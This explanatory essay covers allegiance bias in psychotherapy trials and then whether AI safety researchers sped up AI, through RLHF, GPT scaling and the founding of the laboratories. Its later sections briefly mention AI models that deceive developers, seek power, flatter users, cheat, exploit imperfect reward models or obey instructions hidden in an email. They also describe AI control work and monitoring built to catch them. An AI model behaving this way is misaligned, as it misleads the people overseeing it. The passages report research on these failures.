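Suppose two therapies are equally good, supporters of each run half the trials, and the results follow a bell curve. A correlation of 0.262 then implies that the therapy a team supports comes out ahead in about 61% of trials, compared with 50% if allegiance made no difference. The 1999 figure would imply about 93%.

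Trials usually report the difference between two therapies in standard deviations of patients' scores. If that difference typically varied by 0.3 from trial to trial (an invented but plausible figure), supporters' trials would on average favour their own therapy by about 0.08 more than neutral trials would. A shift of that size matters because many differences between therapies are also small. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review that put humanistic therapies only 0.13 behind cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). A narrow win for the researchers' own therapy can therefore be read as close to a draw, while a large win should remain after correcting for the shift.

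Allegiance also seems to matter when researchers compare a therapy with usual care, a waiting list or some other control. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) examined 240 such trials from 30 reviews. The odds ratio in favour of the therapy was 1.31 times as large in trials with an allegiant author (95% range 1.03 to 1.66). If 40% of patients recover without a therapy and 50% recover with it in neutral trials, an allegiant trial would typically report about 57% recovering with it, a benefit of 17 percentage points instead of 10.

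Results varied a lot around the average. In 12 of the 30 reviews, the trials without an allegiant author had the larger effects. The ratio was 2.39 when the therapy's inventor had also trained or supervised the therapists, but that figure comes from few reviews and could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.99. For CBT, the ratio was 1.07, indistinguishable from no allegiance effect.

### Recent studies

Recent results are mixed, and less reassuring than some of their conclusions suggest. Maddox and Berle (2024), in *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, found no association between allegiance and outcome in 17 trials of this therapy. But they also found very little allegiance in those trials, so an association would have been hard to detect.

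Schünemann and her colleagues studied 50 comparisons of humanistic therapies with other therapies. They concluded that there was no clear evidence of an allegiance effect, because allegiance significantly predicted only two of the five outcomes they tested. Their estimates for symptoms look rather different:

| When symptoms were measured | Humanistic therapy's disadvantage, researchers favouring the rival | Its disadvantage in other trials | p-value of the gap |
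|---|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Follow-up | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The disadvantage more than halves in both rows, but only the second result is statistically significant. The researchers tested many possible influences, so one significant result could be luck, but these numbers don't show that allegiance was harmless. A newer analysis of family-based treatments, *Is there an allegiance bias on the efficacy of systemic therapy?* (2026), reported an allegiance bias in trials with children and adolescents.

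### Bias, or good judgement about what works

In *Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research* (2009), the psychologists Yan Leykin and Robert DeRubeis distinguish an association between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and their results from a bias that allegiance causes. Researchers might come to favour a therapy because it works. Their later trials would then tend to support it even if every trial was fair, and correcting the results for allegiance would remove a real difference between therapies.

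A possibility between these two is that enthusiasts deliver their own therapy unusually well, so patients in their trials really do recover more often. The recovery rates would be accurate for those trials but too high to expect at a clinic whose therapists had ordinary training and no special enthusiasm.

Researchers can bias a trial without being dishonest, for example by choosing a weak rival therapy, giving their own therapists more training, or recruiting better ones. The humanistic trials are a possible example. Researchers often used humanistic therapy as the control condition, and only about half of the versions they tested met Schünemann's criteria for a genuine treatment given by trained therapists.

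Researchers can also leave disappointing trials unpublished. *How Effective is Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Depression?* (September 2026) gives a conventional estimate of 0.72 standard deviations for therapy's effect on depression, but only 0.18 after correcting for missing small studies with poor results. The average treated patient does better than 76% of untreated patients under the first estimate and 57% under the second. The correction may go too far, because small trials sometimes provide more intensive therapy, which could actually work better. The gap also doesn't measure allegiance alone, since journals and researchers with no allegiance to the therapy also prefer positive results.

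*Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences* tested whether good judgement explains the association by looking only at trauma therapies believed to be equally effective. If researchers favoured what worked, allegiance should have predicted nothing there, but it explained 12% of the variance. This is good evidence for bias, although the belief that the therapies are equally effective comes from the same kind of trials. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, which covered 79 comparisons, found a stronger association where the methods were worse. That also suggests bias, since a preference based on good judgement should predict the results of careful trials at least as well as those of careless ones.

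Zimmerman and Marcus (2024), in *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*, examined allegiance more directly, using 19 pairs of trials in which researchers with opposite allegiances had compared the same two therapies for the same disorder. If one therapy is really better, both teams should find it superior. In 10 of the pairs, one team found its own therapy superior while the other favored its own or found no difference. Zimmerman (2021), in *Allegiance Association or Bias?*, reported this pattern in five of the seven most closely matched pairs. Bias need not explain all 10 cases, because when a therapy really is better, one small trial can find it superior while another finds no difference. Real differences between the therapies seemed the best explanation for a minority of the pairs.

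CBT is the best example of a therapy whose results may not depend on researchers' allegiance. Maddox and Berle describe a 2010 meta-analysis in which CBT still did better than other therapies after a correction for allegiance. They also describe an earlier reanalysis of depression trials, in which allegiance predicted half of the variation in outcomes in studies before 1987 but had no strong effect in later ones. Better methods may have reduced the bias, or the researchers who once championed CBT may have been right about it.

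The evidence suggests that bias causes part of the association, but nobody can say how much. The people studying the question have allegiances too. Munder and his colleagues found a stronger association in meta-analyses by researchers who already believed in allegiance bias, as the blog post *allegiance effects* (2016) points out.

### A sceptic and a believer run the same experiment

Correlations across trials don't settle this dispute because different teams' trials also differ in many other ways, including the patients, the therapists and the rival treatment. Two researchers in another field removed most such differences.

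Richard Wiseman, a psychologist who doubts that psychic abilities exist, had tested whether people can sense an unseen stare and found no effect. Marilyn Schlitz, who believes in such abilities, had found one. *Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring* describes the experiment they ran together in October 1995 at Wiseman's laboratory at the University of Hertfordshire. Each tested 16 people from the same pool, with the same equipment and procedure.

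A participant sat alone while electrodes on two fingers recorded small electrical changes in the skin linked to arousal. The experimenter watched the participant on a television screen in a room about 20 metres away. The experimenter stared at the screen for 16 periods of 30 seconds and directed attention elsewhere for another 16, in an order neither of them knew beforehand.

Schlitz's participants reacted more when she was staring (p = 0.04), while Wiseman's showed no significant difference (p = 0.64). The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if staring has no effect. These two results don't show that the experimenter mattered, because one result can be significant and another non-significant without a significant difference between them. When Wiseman and Schlitz compared their groups directly, the difference was not significant (p = 0.17).

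They repeated the experiment at Schlitz's laboratory at the Institute of Noetic Sciences, and again only she obtained a significant effect. If staring has no effect and the test is sound, she had about a one in 40 chance of a significant result in the expected direction each time, and about a one in 1,600 chance of two in a row. Luck seemed an inadequate explanation.

The third experiment did not reproduce the earlier results. *Of two minds* (Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues, 2006) suggests that either something about the new study disrupted a real psychic effect, or the first two results came from chance or unnoticed flaws. The second explanation is much more plausible because it does not require an unknown human ability.

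The joint experiments test experimenter effects more directly than the psychotherapy correlations because the believer and the sceptic test the same claim in the same way. Whether or not people can sense a stare, both experimenters should get the same result. A consistent difference would have to come from what the experimenters did or who their participants were, and could not arise just because one of them had sensibly chosen to believe something true.

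The first experiment did not fully rule out differences between the experimenters' participants, since most people went to whichever experimenter was free. Random assignment would have been better. The experiment also could not show how an experimenter might affect the results. Schlitz's participants reported somewhat more belief in psychic abilities, perhaps because she greeted them differently or perhaps by chance.

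### Which remedies work

Psychotherapy researchers have run at least one similar trial. In *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects* (2011), Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues jointly tested three treatments for binge eating disorder at two sites. The researchers favored different treatments among the three, but the treatments' relative results did not differ between the sites. Joint trials are probably the best protection available against allegiance bias, because opponents who agree on a procedure in advance can each object to a weak version of the therapy they favor. However, one trial can't show that this generally works, because nobody knows whether these researchers would have reached conflicting results in separate trials.

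Using the same therapists for both treatments is a less complete solution because the therapists may themselves prefer one treatment, as Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues (2012) point out in *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?* Researchers can also check recordings to see whether therapists are delivering each therapy properly. Among the trials that Dragioti and her colleagues studied, the allegiance effect disappeared in those with such a check (a ratio of 0.99) but not in those without one (a ratio of 1.54). The ranges around those figures overlap a lot, so the difference could be due to chance.

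Registration requires researchers to publish a trial's design and main outcome before they recruit the first patient. They then can't quietly switch to whichever outcome turned out best, and there is a public record of the trial even if its results are never published. A group of leading medical journals has required registration for publication since 2005, but *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials* reports that many mental health researchers still don't register their trials in advance.

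The most striking evidence for registration comes from heart disease trials. Kaplan and Irvin reported in 2015 that 17 of 30 large American trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when registration had become normal. Other things changed over the same years, including the standard of ordinary care, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

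Outside assessors who don't know which treatment patients had should prevent researchers' hopes from affecting symptom scores. But patients may reveal their treatment, and assessors can't correct an unfair choice of rival therapy. It is also unclear whether assessors rate improvement more strictly than patients do. Miguel, Harrer and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression*, describe mixed findings from earlier comparisons, and a 2010 meta-analysis by Cuijpers and colleagues suggested that clinicians' ratings might show larger benefits than patients' own.

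The same difficulty affects attempts to judge whether a motivated research community is making its target outcome more likely. Its members often know the most about the problem and produce most of the evidence, so their reports of progress should be checked by people who would be content to find no progress. Such people may not exist. Dragioti and her colleagues had to exclude nine of the 41 reviews they considered suitable because every trial in them had an allegiant author. A community can arrange a check itself, as Huntington's families did by volunteering for the tominersen trial. Without such a check, outsiders should heavily discount reports of small gains, even when they have no reason to doubt the researchers' honesty.

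## AI safety researchers and the building of advanced AI

AI safety researchers want advanced AI to arrive without causing a catastrophe. Their community grew out of a small circle of writers and philosophers who, from about 2000, expected machines to become more intelligent than people and feared that nobody would be able to control them. The best known was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People who shared this fear later helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They may therefore have brought the danger closer, as Szilard may have done with his letter to Roosevelt.

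For much of the past decade, the community's stated plan was to make alignment research advance faster than capabilities research. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems do what people intend, while capabilities research makes them more able, whatever people use them for. Under this plan, a project that sped up AI a little could still be worthwhile if it did more for alignment. But the same work often advances both. For example, a system that follows instructions more reliably is better aligned, and more people will pay for it.

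### How fear of AI helped to found the laboratories

Shane Legg gave talks about the risks of advanced AI before he co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, according to Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026). He was also an early member of LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky started. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded a lot of AI safety research, was one of DeepMind's early investors.

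After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, some people feared that Google would control advanced AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that December.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Muehlhauser wrote his field histories, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant-maker expected the partnership to do more good than the money itself. The grant was roughly a quarter of all the donations OpenAI's non-profit reports having received, but Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, so the money probably mattered only for a couple of years. Open Philanthropy's endorsement may have mattered for longer,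 by reassuring safety-minded researchers that OpenAI was a good place to work.

Dario Amodei, who led much of OpenAI's research, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues, partly over disagreements about safety. They founded Anthropic in 2021.

Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, by interesting people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but his account broadly fits the history. That history shows only that fear of AI helped create DeepMind and OpenAI, however. Google started a deep learning group, Google Brain, in 2011 for reasons other than fear of AI, and in 2017 that group's researchers helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models.

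### How human feedback training works

A newly trained language model predicts how a piece of text will continue. If someone types a question, it may produce more questions, because web pages often list several together. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to produce answers that people like. OpenAI's InstructGPT, from early 2022, used these steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reinforcement learning.
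2. The model writes several answers to each of a new set of requests, and people rank them.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts the rankings.
4. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model treats the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

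1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance is 73%. In the last step, the algorithm tries to maximise

score − β × (how far the model has moved from its starting point),

where β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the language model tends to find strange answers that score highly only because the reward model is imperfect.

This helps with alignment because people can often recognise a good answer even when they can't write down rules for producing one. But it rewards whatever looks good to the person judging, which may include convincing mistakes.

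Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, knew about this weakness. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he explains that he wanted to build the simple version first so that researchers could study how it failed and then improve it. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems. In the first major paper, published in 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated figure to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons. Another OpenAI team, started by Geoffrey Irving, completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

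### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Safety-minded researchers also helped make the models larger. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever did most of the work on the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, but Ngo credits Amodei with pushing to scale it up to GPT-2 and then GPT-3. Amodei argued that safety research needed a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Ngo believes that Irving supported this strategy and Christiano opposed it within OpenAI.

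In January 2020, Amodei's group published a paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with size. When data and computing power were not the limit,

prediction error ∝ (number of parameters)^−0.076,

where parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Ten times as many parameters therefore reduce the error by about 16%. This told companies roughly what they would get for their money before they spent it. But a team at Baidu had reported similar regularities in 2017, so the idea was not OpenAI's alone. Ngo first criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold the paper back, then retracted this after commenters produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed publication for about six months.

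GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters. In OpenAI's later tests, labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion. The InstructGPT paper uses the name GPT-3 for the original model, without fine-tuning. Ngo describes the larger model as already having had supervised fine-tuning, which would make the result a striking success for reinforcement learning over imitation. In the paper's tests, training GPT-3 to imitate good answers improved its results, and reinforcement learning then improved them further. Ngo also accepts that the smaller model's advantage might shrink a lot after accounting for its training to please these labellers.

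Another OpenAI project, WebGPT, let a model browse the internet. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers the team's leader, John Schulman, arguing that the project was alignment research because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined the project. Someone from the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing.

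DeepMind's language models had a similar origin. The company's leaders had expected advanced AI to come from agents acting in simulated worlds and had paid relatively little attention to GPT-2. According to Sebastian Mallaby's history *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, Irving moved to DeepMind and persuaded his new colleagues that they were already behind in a race. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. In its first paper, Anthropic described building a general language assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly.

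### Ngo's charge

Ngo begins with how safety researchers justified these projects. Someone deciding whether to help build a stronger language model has to compare what would happen if they helped with what would happen if they didn't. There are many plausible accounts of what would happen without their help, and a person who wants an exciting, well-paid job can, without lying, concentrate on the ones that make the job look useful. Ngo says he joined OpenAI in large part because he wanted prestige.

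He compares such reasoning to an investor's plan to buy into a bubble and sell before it bursts. The plan might work, but that depends on what many other people do, and they are making similar plans.

A community can correct individual mistakes if its members criticise one another, but Ngo thinks the AI safety community was too afraid of offending powerful people. He can't find any public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there. He argues that people therefore took Christiano's good reputation as evidence that OpenAI's whole strategy was sound, including the parts Christiano opposed. Ngo says he did no better. When he reread an early post criticising the community's silence about AI companies, he found that he had voted against it, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI.

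Someone who worked on communications at DeepMind from 2018 writes in the comments that staff there advised researchers to dismiss questions about AI causing human extinction as science fiction alarmism, and that it took months of internal argument to change this advice.

Ngo concludes that this was pessimization, because the community had promised to advance alignment faster than capabilities and then did much of the most important capabilities work. The researchers resembled the rocket engineers who turned to military work, except that they mostly had their own safety arguments for each step. In an earlier post, quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Ngo warned that the community was trusting Anthropic too much, as it had once trusted OpenAI.

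He is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he doesn't think anyone can reliably work out such large effects. He is more confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they intend should not have great power. He also doesn't think the community is unusually dishonest. He makes exceptions, notably for Altman, whose stated motives he no longer believes, but he considers alignment researchers more earnest about their effect on the world than any other community of similar size. He criticizes the community as a whole for its results and for deceiving itself, which sincere people can also do.

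### The overhang argument

Some safety researchers argued that faster progress now would make AI safer later by reducing an overhang, which is a stock of some resource, usually computer chips, that developers could suddenly put to use. If the supply of chips doubles every year whatever AI researchers do, and they put off a line of work for three years, whoever then starts it will have eight times as many chips. They might make in months an advance that would otherwise have taken years, which would give society less time to react.

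Christiano used a version of this argument to defend RLHF. Without RLHF, he wrote, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to invest when they realised their mistake. He thought it much better for the first systems that transform society to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, since developers would then have less room for a sudden increase in spending. He also expected researchers to do most of the useful safety work when they could study systems that are nearly dangerous.

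The argument is therefore for giving up time now to gain time later. Suppose that faster work makes dangerous AI arrive 12 months earlier but lengthens the final, most informative stage by 3 months. The period before that stage then shrinks by 15 months, so the trade is worthwhile only if a month in the final stage is worth more than five months before it. That could be true, but nobody has measured what a month is worth in either period.

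Ngo objects that the supply of chips depends on what AI researchers do. AI investment accounted for 39% of the growth in US real GDP in the first nine months of 2025, and ChatGPT helped attract that money. He also complains that people used the argument to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. He recalls that Altman argued that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the overhang of chips, and then planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

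Many safety researchers now take seriously the possibility that AI systems will soon improve their own software very quickly, without needing more chips. Ngo, who doesn't expect this, thinks it would defeat what remains of the overhang argument. One commenter reasonably replied that such a process would still run more slowly on fewer chips, so starting it before the world had built more would be safer. Another answered that the process now seems likely to start just as the supply of chips is growing fastest, which would be almost the worst time.

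The overhang argument works best for research that doesn't encourage anyone to buy more chips. RLHF and ChatGPT are poor examples, because they helped show investors that language models could be a popular product.

### Whether someone else would have built the same systems

Christiano's other main defence is that RLHF would have happened without him. In the discussion of his post, he argues that Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and would have built ChatGPT or something equally good anyway. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that Schulman had safety motives too, and might not have done the work if people had argued strongly that it would speed up commercial AI.

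That exchange shows why the answer can differ for one researcher and for the whole community. If two people are both ready to press a button, each can truthfully say that staying at home would have made no difference, even though nobody would have pressed it if both had stayed at home. Many safety-minded researchers helped build ChatGPT, Sparrow and Anthropic's chatbot Claude, so none of the three shows what would have happened without the community.

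The best evidence comes from companies whose language work had no obvious connection to AI safety.

| Date made public | System | Developer | Prominent safety-minded researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG, 17 billion parameters | Microsoft | None apparent |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, 175 billion | OpenAI | Amodei and others |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α, 200 billion | Huawei | None apparent |
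| May 2021 | LaMDA, a chatbot (demonstration only) | Google | None apparent |
| December 2021 | Gopher, 280 billion | DeepMind | Irving |
| September 2022 | Character.AI, a chatbot service | Former Google engineers | None apparent |
| September 2022 | Sparrow, a chatbot (paper only) | DeepMind | Irving |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Schulman and others |
| March 2023 | Claude | Anthropic | The founders |

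Large language models and chatbots were clearly coming. Google trained LaMDA on people's ratings of its answers without reinforcement learning, so there was at least one other way to make a usable chatbot. But Google had not released LaMDA widely, and most of the rival models came after GPT-3 had shown that such a large model was worth building. Ngo himself rejects the strongest form of the claim against OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao's view that large language models could only have come from there. His reason is that computing power was getting cheaper for everyone.

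It is harder to determine how much RLHF itself added. Two OpenAI models from 2022 allow a partial comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning. Christiano thinks the difference between them was modest, and that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because few people had noticed how good language models had become. One user who tried text-davinci-002 and then ChatGPT found ChatGPT much better at conversation. But text-davinci-002 also learned from human ratings, so comparing it with text-davinci-003 tests reinforcement learning rather than human feedback in general. OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data.

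Habryka found support for his view in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. He thought Sydney showed how a chatbot behaves without RLHF, and that such a product wasn't commercially viable. This would be strong evidence if he was right about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, but he was relying on an outsider's guess.

Some researchers have also tried to hold back ideas. Ngo reports that an independent researcher known as Janus discovered chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in steps, more than a year before it became widely known, and did not publicise it. A Google team published the technique in January 2022. Another researcher had also urged EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, to keep it quiet, but now doubts that this achieved much and is unsure about doing it again. Keeping quiet seems to have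 delayed one technique by about a year at best.

### How many months

Christiano guesses that his own work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI closer by a few days, and that the release of ChatGPT brought it closer by one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment, in a year when he thought total AI investment was $200–500 billion. Christiano agreed that an increase of 2–5% was plausible and guessed that it would bring advanced AI closer by one or two weeks. Habryka later raised his estimate by half, after analysts reported that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months. He also thought that this money would do three to five times as much to speed up advanced AI as the average dollar of AI investment. Applying both of Habryka's adjustments to Christiano's guess gives about one to three and a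 half months. Neither of them did this calculation, and it relies on several guesses.

Ngo doesn't estimate how much he thinks the community sped up AI. One of his critics, who agrees that it did, puts the total at 24 to 48 months at most, but doesn't explain how they reached that figure.

The dates in the table allow a rough check on the effect of scaling. The largest published language models of this type grew about elevenfold in a year, from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to the 17 billion of Microsoft's model. At that rate, a model of GPT-3's size would have appeared in early 2021, eight or nine months after GPT-3. Huawei produced one 11 months after GPT-3, and Microsoft and Nvidia announced a larger model 17 months after GPT-3.

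A lead of about 8 to 17 months therefore seems reasonable for this step. It could have been longer, because Huawei and the others had GPT-3 to copy and Microsoft was responding to GPT-2, which Amodei had also pushed for. But reaching one stage a year early does not mean that every later stage also comes a year early. GPT-3 ran on chips that already existed, while later systems needed many more chips than the world had. Unless the extra investment made up for that shortage, much of the lead would have disappeared.

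On this evidence, RLHF alone probably brought advanced AI closer by weeks or a few months, while the community as a whole may have done so by several months to a year or more. The larger figure comes mainly from Amodei's scaling work and the founding of OpenAI. An effect of zero is hard to believe, because rivals would have to have been ready to take every step at almost the same time. Christiano and Ngo also have reasons to favour their own conclusions, since Christiano is judging his own work and Ngo wants researchers to leave their current projects for the kind of research he now does.

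### Whether the total effect was good or bad

If AI safety researchers' only effect had been to bring advanced AI a year closer, most people who fear it would call that a loss. But the researchers may also have made AI safer than it would otherwise have been.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing AI systems, makes this argument in his reply to Ngo. He agrees that alignment research made AI more profitable, and says he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano. But he thinks the current situation could easily have been worse. AI systems with today's abilities might have done much more damage. Their reasoning might not have appeared as text that people can monitor, and they might have been useless for the open-ended work that safety research requires. Marks thinks building AI from language models is probably responsible for much of the better outcome, and the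 researchers Ngo criticises helped bring about that approach.

Ngo agrees that several things have gone better than expected but attributes most of them to luck. Neither can show that he is right, because nobody knows what kind of AI would have come first if Irving and Amodei had worked on something else.

Another commenter doubts that the most useful alignment work needed the safety community. The commenter argues that companies have to stop their products from misbehaving in obvious ways, so they would have developed something like RLHF when they needed it. Safety researchers could meanwhile have worked on problems that companies had no reason to notice. This objection is strongest if others would have built RLHF soon anyway, but in that case introducing it early also did little harm. Christiano can claim that introducing RLHF early had a large benefit but hardly changed the timing of events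 only if the extra time to study its failures was especially valuable, which he believes it was.

The other possible benefit is that people who worry about AI now run some of the leading companies. One commenter suggests that if all of them had refused to build it, Google Brain, Facebook and Nvidia would have continued more slowly, with fewer leaders willing to say in public that AI might be dangerous. Governments might then have dismissed the warnings as coming from outsiders. The pauses of 2026 are some evidence that leaders who worry about AI behave differently.

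Anthropic's delay with Claude is a clearer example, but it can support either side. Amodei says that Anthropic had a working chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT and held it back to avoid speeding up the race. Ngo praises the decision. But OpenAI then released ChatGPT and won most of the public's attention, so the delay may have gained very little time. A commenter wonders whether the world would be safer if Anthropic had gone first and gained the influence that OpenAI now has. Ngo responds to such arguments by saying that Amodei had helped make OpenAI so formidable.

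The community also struggles to give credit to those who refused to take part. In early 2023, Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague discussed several ways to make language models more capable and decided not to publish or pursue them. He says the group got almost no credit for this and had difficulty raising money and keeping staff until its funding improved in 2026. If researchers lose influence by holding back, those who remain influential will mostly be the ones who found reasons to build.

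Even with hindsight, it isn't clear that Christiano's choice was unreasonable. In the discussion, someone pointed out that Yudkowsky, who is much more pessimistic than Christiano, had welcomed a follow-up paper on using human feedback to train models to write summaries. He liked that the paper predicted its method would break down if pushed too far, and then measured when it did. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that the work was a reasonable bet that turned out badly, rather than a predictable mistake.

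## AI safety researchers and the chance that AI is safe

AI safety researchers may have made a catastrophe less likely overall, even if they brought advanced AI closer by a year. Nobody can check yet, because the outcome they want lies in the future. For now, the useful evidence is how much work they do and whether it changes how developers and governments behave.

### People and money

In 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, governance or advocacy. These figures leave out many academics and Chinese groups, and include some people who work mostly on other things. The total by late 2026 is probably a few thousand. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that the leading companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic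 flight.

Funding has grown faster. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to AI safety at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion likely in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expect to give a total of about $1.85 billion in 2026, up from roughly $570 million in 2025. These totals count some money twice because funders also give through one another.

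Spending on AI as a whole is far larger than safety funding. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That is around $390 for every dollar from the safety funders. The funders' total leaves out companies' own safety spending, and some of the $725 billion has nothing to do with AI, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

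More donations would not quickly narrow it either, because the field is short of people with enough experience to direct others. Coefficient Giving reports that its main limit is staff time. A recruitment post for its AI teams, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but have very few advisers to find projects for them. Beginners are more plentiful. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

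### What researchers expected to contribute

In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them to imagine that the safety community had prevented a catastrophe that AI would otherwise have caused, and to say how.

Eight of the researchers mentioned technical solutions, and five of them meant thorough safety tests for the most advanced models. Seven mentioned regulation, usually rules that would require such tests before release. Six thought the community would spread caution and safety tools among AI developers, four hoped for a better basic understanding of the problem, and three wanted to slow AI down. These numbers count the people who raised each subject and don't measure how many agreed. Nobody from MIRI took part.

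Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, hoped developers would notice a dangerous trend in their tests of earlier models and already have a written plan for responding to it. They could then act before building the dangerous model.

### Safety methods that developers use

Training on human feedback spread well beyond the researchers who developed it out of concern about AI. Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train its Llama 2 chat model (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). Meta was not founded out of concern about AI, so ordinary commercial interest was enough for it to adopt the method once it existed.

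Developers also use methods closer to the community's original worries. Anthropic's researchers measure alignment with Petri, an open-source tool that puts a model through long, hostile conversations to see whether it misbehaves. They also have AI models read the reasoning of other AI models to catch cheating. Redwood Research, a non-profit, has done much of the early work on this kind of safeguard, which it calls AI control. Its researchers assume a model might be working against its developers and test whether monitoring would still catch it.

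Adoption has been less steady for interpretability, which tries to explain what a model is doing by examining its internal workings. It was the most popular research direction among McLean's interviewees, with six in favour and two against. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its interpretability work, according to Transformer.

Even without safety researchers, companies would have had stronger commercial reasons to fix some of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied than others. A business will not keep paying for a model that invents facts, leaks private information, or obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email. Companies would therefore have fixed those failures anyway, though perhaps later and more crudely. They have less commercial reason to reduce flattery, because many users enjoy it. They have the least reason to fix a model that seeks power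 or deceives its developers only in rare circumstances, since customers may not see that behavior until it does serious damage.

The community therefore probably makes the most difference to technical safety by working on failures that have not yet hurt anyone's sales. There is also the least evidence that its methods work on those failures.

### Twenty-eight researchers and Claude

In their main experiment, published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do some of this research themselves. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 one alignment failure at a time and several public benchmarks that measured it. Five copies worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, saw the scores, and tried again.

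They scored each method on a benchmark by how much of the remaining safety gap it closed:

(new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score).

A training method that raises a model's honesty from 40% of cases to 85% closes 75% of the gap to complete honesty. The researchers combined these percentages across benchmarks using the geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps gives an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

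The agents had to write up each method before seeing its results, much as researchers must when they register a clinical trial. For all ten failures, their top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods they found also worked on larger models.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

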